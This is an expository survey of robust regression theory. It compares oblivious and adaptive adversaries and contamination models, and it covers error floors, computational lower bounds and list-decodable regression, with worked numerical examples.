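# Oblivious and adaptive adversaries in robust regression and estimation

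## What does it mean for an adversary to be oblivious?

Robust statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from data when part of it is wrong. The errors might come from a faulty sensor, a typing mistake or a person who wants the analysis to fail. An analyst seldom knows which, so theorists tend to imagine an adversary who picks the errors to do as much damage as possible. The possible damage depends on what the adversary knows when picking them. An *oblivious* adversary chooses the errors without seeing the data, while an *adaptive* adversary sees the data first. However, researchers use "oblivious" for two different kinds of ignorance, and in linear regression the kind can determine whether an analyst can recover when most of the data is corrupted.

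### Regression and one bad response

Linear regression estimates how an output depends on some inputs. Each of n observations consists of d input numbers, the *covariates* x, and one output, the *response* y. The model is

y = x·β + noise,

where x·β means that each covariate gets multiplied by its own coefficient and the products added up. The analyst knows x and y and wants the coefficients β. The covariates of all n observations, stacked as the rows of a table, make up the *design*.

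The standard method is least squares, which picks the β with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the gap between an observed response and the fitted one. With a single covariate and a line through the origin, the least squares estimate is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². A cruder method is to compute the slope y/x for each observation and take the median.

Here are five observations with a true slope of 2 and a little noise. The last two columns are missing a decimal point.

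| x | y | y/x | y with one typing error | y/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.10 | 2.1 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 2.05 | 8.2 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1.98 | 99 | 19.80 |

On the clean data both methods give a slope of 2.00. After the typing error, least squares gives 10.10, while the median gives 2.05. The least-squares slope changes so much because the method squares the residuals. A line of slope 2 misses the bad response by 89, which adds 7,921 to the sum of squares, so a line that fits all four good points badly has a smaller total. Each further unit added to the fifth response raises the least-squares slope by 1/11, without limit, whereas the median stays at 2.05 however large that response becomes.

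An *outlier* is an observation that lies far from the pattern of the rest. Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to outliers by its *breakdown point*, the fraction of corrupted observations at which its worst-case error becomes unbounded. One corrupted observation is enough for least squares, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is close to zero in a large sample. The median of slopes has a breakdown point of about one half. If two of five observations are bad, the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the three good slopes, but if three are bad, an adversary can put it anywhere.

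A bounded error can still be large, so theorists also study how the error changes as data accumulate. An estimator is *consistent* if its error tends to zero as the sample grows, and an *error rate* is a formula for how fast the error shrinks. With n observations, d covariates and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance σ², least squares has an average squared prediction error of about σ²d/n, as d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer recall in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020). With ten covariates and σ = 1, that error is about 0.01 for a thousand observations and 0.0001 for a hundred thousand.

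Suppose an adversary controls a small fraction ε of the observations, both covariates and responses. For Gaussian data, the best achievable error in β (this time not squared) is then of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), a result that *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. More data shrink the √(d/n) term but not the ε term, so no estimator is consistent in this setting, though good ones are far from breaking down.

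### Blind to the covariates, or blind to the sample

In the regression model of d'Orsi and colleagues, the adversary chooses n errors, one for each row, before the design is drawn. The errors may be of any size, provided that a fraction α of them are at most 1 in absolute value. The rows with those small errors are the *inliers*, and ε = 1 − α is the corrupted fraction. The adversary may know β and the analyst's method, but it cannot tie an error to the covariates of its row. The errors can also be random, if they are statistically independent of the design. This kind of corruption is *design-oblivious*. A fair physical example would be a cable that adds bursts of interference to the response readings at times unrelated to the covariates.

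Work on other estimation problems uses the word differently. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study how to decide whether a Gaussian distribution has mean zero, a task with no covariates and no responses. Their oblivious adversary picks which εn positions in the data set to corrupt and what to put there, and only then does nature draw the sample. It may know the distribution and the algorithm. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, likewise require the adversary to commit before the draw, though theirs does it by swapping the true distribution for a nearby one. An adversary under such a rule is *sample-oblivious*. Its opposite, the adaptive adversary, inspects the drawn sample and then decides which observations to alter and how. (The definitions also differ in what an adversary may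 delete, which matters for the full ranking of contamination models.)

Canonne and colleagues give a practical reason to care whether an adversary can see the sample. In a data poisoning attack, someone slips malicious examples into the training data of a machine learning system. If an attacker who cannot see the rest of the data is strictly weaker than one who can, then keeping training data secret is at least a partial defense. Secrecy alone does not guarantee design-obliviousness, which means that the errors have no connection to the inputs they are paired with.

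For example, suppose the true line is y = 2x plus noise, and the covariates follow a standard normal distribution. A week before the analyst collects any data, a forger prepares a file of fake observations, drawing each x from the same distribution and setting y = 7x plus the same sort of noise. The forger then arranges for the file to end up in the analyst's data set. Because the forger chose every fake observation in advance, without seeing any genuine ones, the attack is sample-oblivious by any reasonable definition.

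The forger's corruption is far from design-oblivious, because the error depends on the covariate. Each planted response differs from the true line by about 5x, which is +10 where x = 2 and −10 where x = −2. A design-oblivious adversary could also add errors of this size, but would have to choose them without seeing the covariates, so +10 would land on rows with x = −2 as often as on rows with x = 2. The forger's data instead form a clean line of their own. If there are as many forged rows as genuine ones, the analyst sees two equally good lines and cannot tell which is the true one. A guarantee for design-oblivious corruption gives no protection here, however well the analyst guarded the sample.

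The implication also fails in the other direction, so neither condition contains the other. After the sample is drawn, an adversary could read the noise term of every row but none of the covariates, and use the noise terms to choose which rows to corrupt with huge errors. This adversary is not sample-oblivious, because it has seen part of the sample. But its errors are still independent of the design (given that the noise is), and the model of d'Orsi and colleagues covers them as long as enough of them are small. The example is artificial. Real attackers read responses, and a response reveals something about its covariates because it contains x·β.

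Different literatures use "oblivious" and "adaptive" differently. In the 2026 regression paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the covariates are always clean, and with probability ε a response comes from a distribution of the adversary's choosing, which may depend on the covariates in the same row. They call this contamination adaptive. Under Blanc and Valiant's definition, the same contamination is oblivious, because each pair is drawn independently and the adversary doesn't inspect the sample. Both usages are defensible within their own literatures, but a theorem about "oblivious" corruption in one may not hold in the other. In regression, a guarantee against oblivious corruption usually assumes that the corruption is independent of the covariates, and an adversary who never sees the sample can still make it depend on them.

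If the corruption is independent of the covariates, linear regression can converge to the true β even when most responses are corrupt, and the uncorrupted fraction α can shrink toward zero provided the sample grows fast enough. But if the adversary can choose corrupted responses based on the covariates, no estimator can guarantee a useful answer once half the data are corrupt.

### Evidence that a problem is hard to compute

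That contrast does not account for computing time. An estimator with an excellent error rate may still be useless if finding it means trying every possible direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a gap of this kind in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*. When the inliers have no noise, about d/α observations are enough to find β with unlimited computing time, but the best known fast algorithms need about d/α². If one observation in a hundred is an inlier, the fast algorithms need about a hundred times as much data.

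There may be a better algorithm that nobody has found. Ruling that out completely would require proving that no fast algorithm can work, and mathematicians do not have the tools for that. They can instead prove it for a restricted class of algorithms and then argue that the class is broad.

The class that comes up most often in this field is *statistical query* (SQ) algorithms, which have no direct access to individual observations. Such an algorithm submits a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, with an error of at most some tolerance τ. In regression, the function might be the first covariate times the response, clipped to the allowed range. The algorithm uses the answer to choose its next query, and it has to succeed for any errors within the tolerance. Averaging a function over n real observations would give an error of about 1/√n, so a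 tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 observations, while the number of queries represents running time. An SQ lower bound proves that every algorithm of this type needs either a very large number of queries or at least one answer so precise that it corresponds to a very large sample.

Feldman, Grigorescu and Reyzin (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, explain why such a proof matters. Most natural algorithms fit the SQ model, including methods based on moments, local search, the usual iterative methods of convex optimization and simulated annealing. Their example is a variant of the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random network. In a network of a million points, exhaustive search can in principle find a hidden group of about 40, but known fast algorithms need a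 group of around 1,000. Feldman and colleagues proved that SQ algorithms cannot find groups much smaller than the known fast algorithms can. They call this "concrete evidence of hardness", which seems about right. The bound does not apply to algorithms that use individual observations rather than averages.

A second kind of evidence comes from *low-degree* lower bounds, which restrict algorithms to polynomials in the data and use the polynomial's degree in place of running time. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a polynomial of degree three. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that polynomials whose degree grows like the logarithm of the problem size capture many of the strongest known methods, and that on many problems they fail where known fast algorithms also fail. The two kinds of evidence are closely related, as the title *Statistical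 Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) suggests, so having both bounds for a problem is weaker evidence of hardness than two independent bounds would be.

Researchers once hoped for a general rule that, under suitable conditions, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of every fast algorithm. Nobody expected to prove it soon, since according to Wein a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. The rule is now known to be false in its standard form. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about somewhat slower algorithms, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the version about fast ones. Mao built random networks that no polynomial of the relevant degree can distinguish from pure chance, though a quick computation of the rank of a matrix can, even after some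 noise is added. The construction relies on error-correcting codes and resembles no regression problem, so it doesn't overturn any particular bound for regression. It does show that symmetry and noise, which researchers had trusted to rule out such exceptions, are not sufficient. Older exceptions were known for problems without noise, where Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve a system of linear equations, can succeed even though low-degree bounds predict failure.

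## How do contamination models rank by what the adversary sees and changes?

A *contamination model* is a set of rules about what the adversary may do, and every guarantee and hardness result in this field holds for a particular model. The models differ in what the adversary can change (only the responses, or whole observations), what it knows when it acts, and whether it can delete good data of its choice or only add bad data.

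One model is *stronger* than another if it allows every corruption that the other allows, and more. An estimator that works under a model also works under every weaker one, and a proof that no estimator can work under a model also applies to every stronger one. Many pairs of models cannot be ranked, because each allows a corruption that the other does not.

In their 2026 paper on corrupted responses, Diakonikolas and colleagues ranked seven contamination models for linear regression. In all seven, the adversary alters the data distribution without seeing the sample, and the observations are then drawn independently from that altered distribution. The clean distribution P has standard Gaussian covariates and responses y = x·β + z, where the noise z is Gaussian with variance σ².

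### Corrupting only the responses

Under *independent additive noise*, a biased coin decides the fate of each row:

y = x·β + z with probability 1 − ε, and y = x·β + γ with probability ε.

The adversary picks the distribution of the error γ, but the coin, the error and the covariates are independent of one another. This is the random version of design-oblivious corruption, as in the example of the cable with bursts of interference.

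Under *independent replacement*, the adversary overwrites the response instead of adding to it, so a corrupted row has y = γ. A sensor that sometimes returns zero behaves this way. The new response is independent of the covariates, but the error is not. If the true slope is 2, a response of zero is 4 too low at x = 2 and 4 too high at x = −2. If 60% of the responses become zero, then 60% of the slopes y/x are zero, and so is their median, whatever the true slope. Additive errors would push the slopes up as often as down, so in a large sample the median would still be close to 2. The true slope remains identifiable under replacement, since only the genuine responses vary with x, but finding it requires a different method. Diakonikolas and colleagues know of no earlier work on this model, and theorems that assume errors independent of the design do not cover it.

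Under *covariate-dependent responses*, the adversary sees the covariates of a row before choosing its corrupted response:

y given x comes from (1 − ε)·N(x·β, σ²) + ε·Qₓ.

Here N(x·β, σ²) is the clean Gaussian distribution of the response, and Qₓ can be a different distribution for every x. Both previous models are special cases. Replacement uses the same Q for every x, and additive noise uses one Q shifted by x·β. The adversary still can't choose which rows it corrupts, because each row is corrupted at random with the same probability.

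A *covariate-dependent rate* removes that restriction by letting the probability of corruption, εₓ, vary with x as long as its average is ε. With a single standard normal covariate, the adversary could corrupt every row where x is above 2 or below −2, about 4.6% of rows, and leave the rest alone.

Letting the corruption rate vary with the covariates rules out consistency. Take σ = 1 and two candidate lines, y = 0.1x and y = −0.1x. To make them indistinguishable, the adversary must corrupt enough responses at each x to hide the gap between the lines there. The construction that Diakonikolas and colleagues use needs about 4% of the responses at x = 0.5, where the lines are close, and about 19% at x = 3. Large covariates are rare, so the average is only about 6%. An adversary limited to a flat rate of 6% can't corrupt 19% of the responses at x = 3, so the analyst can use the rows with large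 covariates to distinguish the lines. This is why estimators can be consistent under covariate-dependent responses when ε is a small constant, though they converge extremely slowly. With a variable rate, the same construction hides any difference in β up to order σε, however much data the analyst collects.

### Corrupting the covariates too

*Huber contamination* lets the adversary invent whole observations:

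(x, y) comes from (1 − ε)·P + ε·Q.

Q can be any distribution, such as the one in the forger's file, which has a slope of 7. Good data disappear only at random, since every region keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its clean probability.

*Total variation contamination* also permits chosen deletion. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. The rule is

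(x, y) comes from Q, where TV(P, Q) ≤ ε.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversary as removing a fraction ε of the probability from anywhere it chooses and putting the same amount elsewhere. With ε = 0.05, it could cut off the highest 5% of responses, which no Huber adversary with the same ε can do. The set of permitted distributions is therefore strictly larger than Huber's, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out. Huber proposed both models, in 1964 and 1965.

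Total variation contamination can also be pictured as an adversary who sees clean observations one at a time, including their responses, and decides whether to replace each one, with an overall replacement probability of at most ε. If the adversary may change only the response, the model lies between contamination at a covariate-dependent rate and full total variation contamination. This adversary can choose to overwrite just the responses that lie far above the true line. An adversary who sees only the covariates can't identify those responses because it doesn't know the noise.

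The remaining model in the ranking, *bounded Huber contamination*, is Huber contamination with a limit on the planted covariates. If φ(x) is the clean density of the covariates and q(x) is their density under Q, then ε·q(x) may not exceed φ(x) anywhere. The condition matters mainly because of an error in a proof Chinot published in 2020, which claimed that clean covariates bring no improvement in the error rate when corrupted responses depend on the covariates. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the distribution in the proof alters the covariates, so it belongs to the bounded Huber model. The claim is false for covariate-dependent responses, but they proved that it holds when the contamination rate depends on the covariates.

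The table gives their partial order, with the step from Huber to total variation added. "Small" means an ε below about one fifth.

| Model | Rule for one observation | Covariates | Next stronger model | Consistency possible at small constant ε? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent additive noise | y = x·β + γ with probability ε | clean | covariate-dependent responses | yes |
| Independent replacement | y = γ with probability ε | clean | covariate-dependent responses | yes |
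| Covariate-dependent responses | y from Qₓ with probability ε | clean | covariate-dependent rate; bounded Huber | yes |
| Covariate-dependent rate | y from Qₓ with probability εₓ, averaging ε | clean | total variation | no |
| Bounded Huber | (x, y) from Q with probability ε, where ε·q(x) ≤ φ(x) | corrupted within a limit | Huber | no |
| Huber | (x, y) from Q with probability ε | corrupted | total variation | no |
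| Total variation | (x, y) from any Q with TV(P, Q) ≤ ε | corrupted | none of these | no |

The four models that rule out consistency all have the same error rate, σ(√(d/n) + ε), up to a constant factor. The important distinction for this problem is therefore whether a model allows consistency, and that boundary lies just above covariate-dependent responses. A model can rule out consistency even if the adversary leaves the covariates clean.

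The order has two branches that meet only at total variation. A covariate-dependent rate and Huber contamination are incomparable. An adversary with a variable rate can corrupt every good response beyond x = 2, while a Huber adversary must leave most of them intact. But a Huber adversary can plant 5% of the observations at x = 10, where clean covariates almost never occur, which is impossible for an adversary who can change only the responses. A covariate-dependent rate is also incomparable with the bounded Huber model, although there the planted covariates have to be less extreme. Additive noise and replacement are incomparable too, unless β is zero, because a corrupted response moves with x·β under additive noise but not under replacement.

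### Adversaries that work on the sample itself

The remaining models do not produce independent draws from one distribution. X′₁, …, X′ₙ denote the clean observations, and X₁, …, Xₙ denote the data the analyst receives.

The oblivious adversary of Canonne and colleagues commits in advance to a set I of εn positions and their values cᵢ:

Xᵢ = cᵢ for i in I, and Xᵢ = X′ᵢ otherwise.

The oblivious adversary can coordinate the planted values, for example so that they balance one another and leave the overall average looking normal, whereas under Huber contamination each bad observation is drawn independently from Q. Neither adversary can pick which good observations to remove based on their values. The oblivious adversary chooses positions before the data are drawn, so it can only replace random good observations. Canonne and colleagues therefore note that their oblivious adversary might as well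 only add points.

The number of bad observations is also random in Huber's model, which makes a strict comparison awkward. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) compares the model with a version that sets a fixed limit on the number. For any estimator, the worst expected error under Huber contamination at rate ε is at most the worst error with a fixed fraction 2ε, plus e^(−nε/3) times the worst error when every observation may be bad. For a thousand observations and ε = 0.05, that multiplier is about 6 in 100 million, so the second term is negligible if errors have an upper limit. If they don't, the expected error is infinite for every estimator, because bad observations always have a tiny chance of being in the majority. Many theorems for Huber contamination avoid this problem by bounding the error with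 high probability instead of on average.

Bateni and Dalalyan's ranking also includes *parameter contamination*, in which each outlier comes from the same family of distributions as the good data but with a different parameter. The forger's observations are an example, since they follow a linear model with the wrong slope. Parameter contamination is a special case of oblivious contamination, so outliers that look plausible individually don't require a stronger model.

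*Malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, gives the adversary a partial view. The observations arrive one by one, and with probability ε the adversary gets to supply the next one, knowing everything that has arrived so far:

Xᵢ = cᵢ(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) with probability ε, and Xᵢ = X′ᵢ otherwise.

Under malicious noise, the adversary doesn't see later observations and can't choose which positions it corrupts. Blanc and colleagues also define a *strong* version, in which chance still selects the positions but the adversary sees the whole sample before filling them. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) applies a similar rule to responses only. Chance selects the rows, and the corrupted response may depend on all the other randomness in the problem. The paper calls this Huber contamination even though the covariates stay clean, so readers have to check the definition.

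Under *strong contamination*, a fully adaptive adversary may replace any εn observations:

Xᵢ ≠ X′ᵢ for at most εn values of i.

Learning theorists have studied almost the same model since 2002 under the name *nasty noise*. In their usual definition, the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with mean εn, though the adversary may choose which datasets get more replacements. A strong contamination adversary can imitate all the other models here almost exactly. To imitate a total variation adversary, for instance, it changes each observation with the same probability as that adversary would. With 10,000 observations and ε = 0.05, that means an average of 500 changes with a standard deviation of about 22, so a budget slightly above 500 is enough.

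Contamination models weaker than strong contamination do not form a single ranking. A malicious adversary sees part of the sample but cannot delete data of its choice, while a total variation adversary can delete data without seeing any of the sample. Either one can do more damage, depending on the task.

Blanc and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how much deletion can matter by comparing malicious noise with nasty noise for algorithms that learn to sort inputs into two classes. If the algorithm must work for every input distribution, the two are essentially equally hard for fast algorithms, because removing good examples amounts to changing the input distribution, which the algorithm must already handle. When the input distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large under standard cryptographic assumptions. For any factor r, there is a problem that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious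 noise at some rate ε but that no fast algorithm can solve under nasty noise at rate ε/r.

In the proof, the labels encode a secret key. An adversary who can only add examples can contradict a genuine label, but the learner then sees both versions and knows that the bit is unreliable. An adversary who can replace examples can flip the bit undetected. This difference matters because some codes can recover from many missing bits whose positions are known, but not from far fewer undetected errors. The problem is artificial, and the gap between the two adversaries shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples. Against those algorithms, an adversary who can only add examples needs one to cancel a good example and a second to add its replacement.

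*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that seeing the sample can make an adversary stronger even when it cannot delete data. The task is to estimate an unknown distribution from a known class. Earlier work had established that a class that is learnable from clean data stays learnable when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not always when one deletes data. Lechner and colleagues found a class that is learnable from clean data but not when an adaptive adversary adds data. Their adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of some other distribution. The example is contrived and needs an infinite domain, but it shows that seeing the sample and deleting from it are separate sources of strength.

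### One cost function for two adversaries

Comparing adaptive and oblivious adversaries fairly requires holding the permitted changes fixed while varying only the knowledge. Blanc and Valiant do this with a cost function ρ(a, b), the price of changing observation a into observation b. Leaving an observation alone costs nothing, and an infinite price forbids the change. Each cost function defines two adversaries:

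- The adaptive adversary sees the sample and may make any changes whose average cost per observation is at most 1.
- The sample-oblivious adversary replaces the clean distribution with another one, provided that clean and corrupted draws can be paired so that the expected cost is at most 1.

For strong contamination, every change has a cost of 1/ε. If ε = 0.05, each replacement costs 20, so a sample of 100 observations, with a total budget of 100, allows five replacements. For the sample-oblivious adversary, 20 times the probability of a change must be at most 1, so that probability is at most 0.05. This is exactly total variation contamination, which is therefore the oblivious counterpart of strong contamination. Huber contamination is not the counterpart because it also prevents the adversary from deleting.

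*Agnostic label noise*, a standard model in classification, uses a different cost function, which assigns cost 1/ε to changing the label and infinite cost to changing the input. The adaptive adversary sees the whole sample and changes up to εn labels. The oblivious adversary changes the labeling rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In regression, this cost function gives the response-only version of total variation contamination.

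Blanc and Valiant model an adversary who only adds data by making each observation blank with probability ε. The adversary can fill in the blanks but change nothing else. The oblivious version is Huber contamination. In the adaptive version, the adversary reads the genuine data before filling in the blanks. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) write in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that this is what security researchers usually mean by data poisoning. Their cost functions applied to changes to whole distributions, while Blanc and Valiant's apply to changes to single observations. Malicious noise and the fixed-value model of Canonne and colleagues have no cost function, but both lie between the oblivious and adaptive additive adversaries. Blanc and Valiant's main theorem shows that the oblivious and adaptive adversaries with the same cost function are equivalent up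 to a polynomial increase in sample size.

Design-oblivious corruption does not fit into this scheme, because a cost function assigns a cost to changing each observation separately, while independence from the covariates is a property of all the errors together. Even the sample-oblivious adversary under the agnostic cost function can choose errors that depend on the covariates, so the equivalence theorem cannot extend a guarantee for independent errors to an adversary who sees the data.

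## Why does corrupting half the data defeat every estimator when responses can be matched to covariates?

An adversary who can corrupt half the responses, and can match each one to its covariates, can make a false regression line fit the data as well as the true one. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) gives the construction in a footnote. The adversary picks a false coefficient vector β′, leaves half the rows alone, and adds x·(β′ − β) to the response in each of the others. Those responses were x·β plus noise, so they become x·β′ plus the same noise.

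Here are ten points without noise. The true slope is 2, the false slope is −1, and the adversary changes the rows with even x.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed y | 2 | −2 | 6 | −4 | 10 | −6 | 14 | −8 | 18 | −10 |
| Error if the true slope is 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −12 | 0 | −18 | 0 | −24 | 0 | −30 |
| Error if the true slope is −1 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

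The analyst sees only the first two rows of the table. These data are consistent with a true slope of 2 and five bad responses at even x, and also with a true slope of −1 and five bad responses at odd x. An estimator must give the same answer in both cases because its input is the same. The smallest possible worst-case error is 1.5, which comes from answering 0.5. The adversary could also have chosen a false slope arbitrarily far from the true one, such as −1,000, so the worst-case error has no limit.

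Even with random noise, the data have the same distribution in both cases. An estimate can't be within half the gap between the slopes of both at once, so the two probabilities of success add up to at most one. The estimator therefore fails half the time or more in at least one case, whatever the sample size.

### What the adversary needs to know

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as a limit for adaptive adversaries, and so does *Robust Regression via Heuristic Corruption Thresholding and Its Adaptive Estimation Variation* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2019). But the attack doesn't require seeing the whole sample. To overwrite a response with x·β′ plus fresh noise, the adversary needs only that row's covariates and the noise level, not the genuine response, the true β or any other row. It can choose the rows by flipping a coin. This is the model of covariate-dependent responses with ε = 1/2.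 A sample-oblivious adversary can do the same by planting whole pairs, as the forger did with a slope of 7.

The adversary needs to match each error to its row. Suppose the five errors at even x are assigned in a different order: −24, −6, −30, −18, −12. The corrupted responses are −20, 2, −18, −2 and 8, with slopes y/x of −10, 0.5, −3, −0.25 and 0.8. Five points still lie on the line of slope 2, and no other line through the origin contains more than one. Design-oblivious errors are mismatched in this way, which is why the Huber-loss estimator of d'Orsi and colleagues can tolerate a corrupt majority.

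### The error floor below one half

If there is no noise and the adversary controls fewer than half the responses, the analyst can recover β exactly. With four bad responses out of ten, six points stay on the true line, and any other line through the origin passes through at most four. In d dimensions, two vectors that each fit (1 − ε)n rows exactly must agree on at least (1 − 2ε)n rows. With Gaussian covariates, two different vectors can't agree on d or more rows, so in a large enough sample only β fits (1 − ε)n rows.

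Bhatia and colleagues showed that a simple algorithm can find it. The algorithm fits least squares, keeps the rows with the smallest residuals, fits again and repeats. For Gaussian covariates, their proof covers an adversary who sees everything before corrupting the responses, provided ε is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. This threshold is far below one half, but it comes from the proof technique, and the algorithm may still work when a larger fraction is corrupted.

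Noise gives the adversary somewhere to hide. Let P₁ and P₂ be the clean distributions of (x, y) under two coefficient vectors β₁ and β₂. As Diakonikolas and colleagues recall in their 2026 paper, if the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε), there are contaminating distributions Q₁ and Q₂ such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

To construct Q₁ and Q₂, let Q₁ add the probability that P₁ lacks wherever P₂ is larger, and let Q₂ do the reverse. Each must add (1 − ε) times the distance between P₁ and P₂. The adversary controls only ε of the total probability, so this amount can be at most ε, which is the condition. Any remaining probability is assigned in the same way in both cases.

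At ε = 1/2 the permitted distance is 1, the largest possible, so the adversary can match any two models however far apart they are. For smaller ε it can match only models that are fairly close. With standard Gaussian covariates, a direct calculation gives the distance between the two models as (2/π)·arctan(‖β₁ − β₂‖/2σ), where ‖β₁ − β₂‖ is the length of the difference. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives the largest gap the adversary can hide. Half of that gap is an error that no estimator can reliably beat:

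σ·tan(πε / (2(1 − ε))).

For small ε this is about 1.6σε.

| Corrupted fraction ε | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error, in multiples of σ | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 16 |

More data do not lower this floor, because the two contaminated distributions are identical. A million observations would describe the mixture very precisely, but the mixture is equally compatible with β₁ and β₂. The same argument applies well beyond regression. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) proves that, in any estimation problem, the best error under Huber contamination is at least of the order of the largest gap between two models within distance ε/(1 − ε). In most cases, consistency then requires the corrupted fraction itself to tend to zero. (Some models that keep the covariates clean escape the floor,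 because the adversary can't match the two lines at every x.)

Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that an estimator can reach the floor up to a constant factor. The *regression depth* of a candidate β measures how evenly its residuals balance. It is the minimum, over all directions u, of the fraction of observations in which u·x and the residual do not have opposite signs. The estimator picks the β with the greatest depth. With one covariate, the estimate is the median of the slopes y/x. Its error has the optimal order σ(√(d/n) + ε), so with ten covariates and ε = 0.05, collecting far more than about 4,000 observations gains little.

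### What fast algorithms achieve

Maximizing regression depth is computationally intractable in high dimensions. The first polynomial-time algorithms that withstand strong contamination appeared around 2018. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart published an algorithm with error of order σε·log(1/ε), close to the minimum possible. It needs about d/ε² observations if the covariates are uncorrelated with equal variance, but about d²/ε² if their covariance is unknown. One way to use the extra data is to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about d²/2 distinct entries, and then rescale the covariates.

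Faster algorithms skip that step, but their performance depends on the *condition number* κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest variance of the covariates over all directions. Some need only about d/ε observations, but they require εκ² to be below a constant. An algorithm from 2021 relaxed this to a limit on εκ, but it needs a sample that grows with d².

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, May 2026) proves that a quadratic number of samples is unnecessary for Gaussian covariates. It keeps the 2021 algorithm, which alternates between fitting β and removing suspicious observations, but improves the analysis. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors from the sample sizes.

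| Method | Covariance | Observations | For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 | Order of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression depth (intractable) | unknown | d/ε² | 100,000 | σε |
| 2019 algorithm | known | d/ε² | 100,000 | σε·log(1/ε) |
| 2019 algorithm | unknown | d²/ε² | 100 million | σε·log(1/ε) |
| 2021 algorithm, original analysis | unknown | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 1 billion | σ√(εκ) |
| 2021 algorithm, 2026 analysis | unknown | d/ε⁴ | 10 million | σ√(εκ) |

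The improvement over the original analysis is large, and the running time is nearly linear in the size of the data when κ is moderate. But the new bound requires fewer observations than the 2019 algorithm only when d exceeds about 1/ε², and its error is larger. With 50 covariates and ε = 0.1, the 2019 algorithm requires fewer observations and has a smaller error.

Adil and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms can't do much better with so little data. An efficient SQ algorithm with error well below σ√(εκ) would need queries so precise that simulating them takes on the order of d² observations. This bound shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so it is meaningful only when ε is not too small compared with 1/log d. They also prove a low-degree bound for large εκ, where fast algorithms may need about d²ε² or dε²κ² observations, whichever is smaller, to do much better than always answering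 β = 0.

Under Huber contamination, an algorithm can remove even the logarithmic factor. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives one that, for standard Gaussian covariates, reaches an error of order σε with about d/ε² observations in almost linear time. The algorithm selects rows by their responses. Among the clean rows it selects, the average covariate vector is proportional to β, so a robust estimate of that average gives an estimate of β.

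### A short list when most data are bad

When more than half the data are corrupted, the analyst can use *list-decodable regression*, which returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to β. For the ten points in the table, the list would contain 2 and −1. If only a fifth of the data are genuine, the adversary can use the rest to create four false lines, so the list needs five entries. In general, if a fraction α of the data is genuine, the list needs about 1/α entries.

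*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) examines what is possible with unlimited computing time. For standard Gaussian covariates, about d/α³ observations are enough to produce a list of order 1/α candidates, one of them within order (σ/α)·√log(1/α) of the truth. Corruption may affect both covariates and responses. In high dimensions, any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α must again have an error of at least order (σ/α)/√log(1/α), however many observations are available. With 10% inliers (α = 0.1), that means an error of roughly ten times the noise level.

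Short lists also require covariates that vary in every direction. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) calls this condition *anti-concentration*. Suppose there is no noise and the analyst can split the data into groups that each contain at least αn rows and fit some line exactly. There are at most 1/α groups, so one of them contains at least a fraction α of the inliers. On those inliers, the group's coefficient vector ℓ and the true vector β give the same responses, so x·(ℓ − β) = 0. Under anti-concentration, fewer than a fraction α of the inliers can satisfy this equation unless ℓ = β, so β must be on the list of the groups' coefficient vectors.

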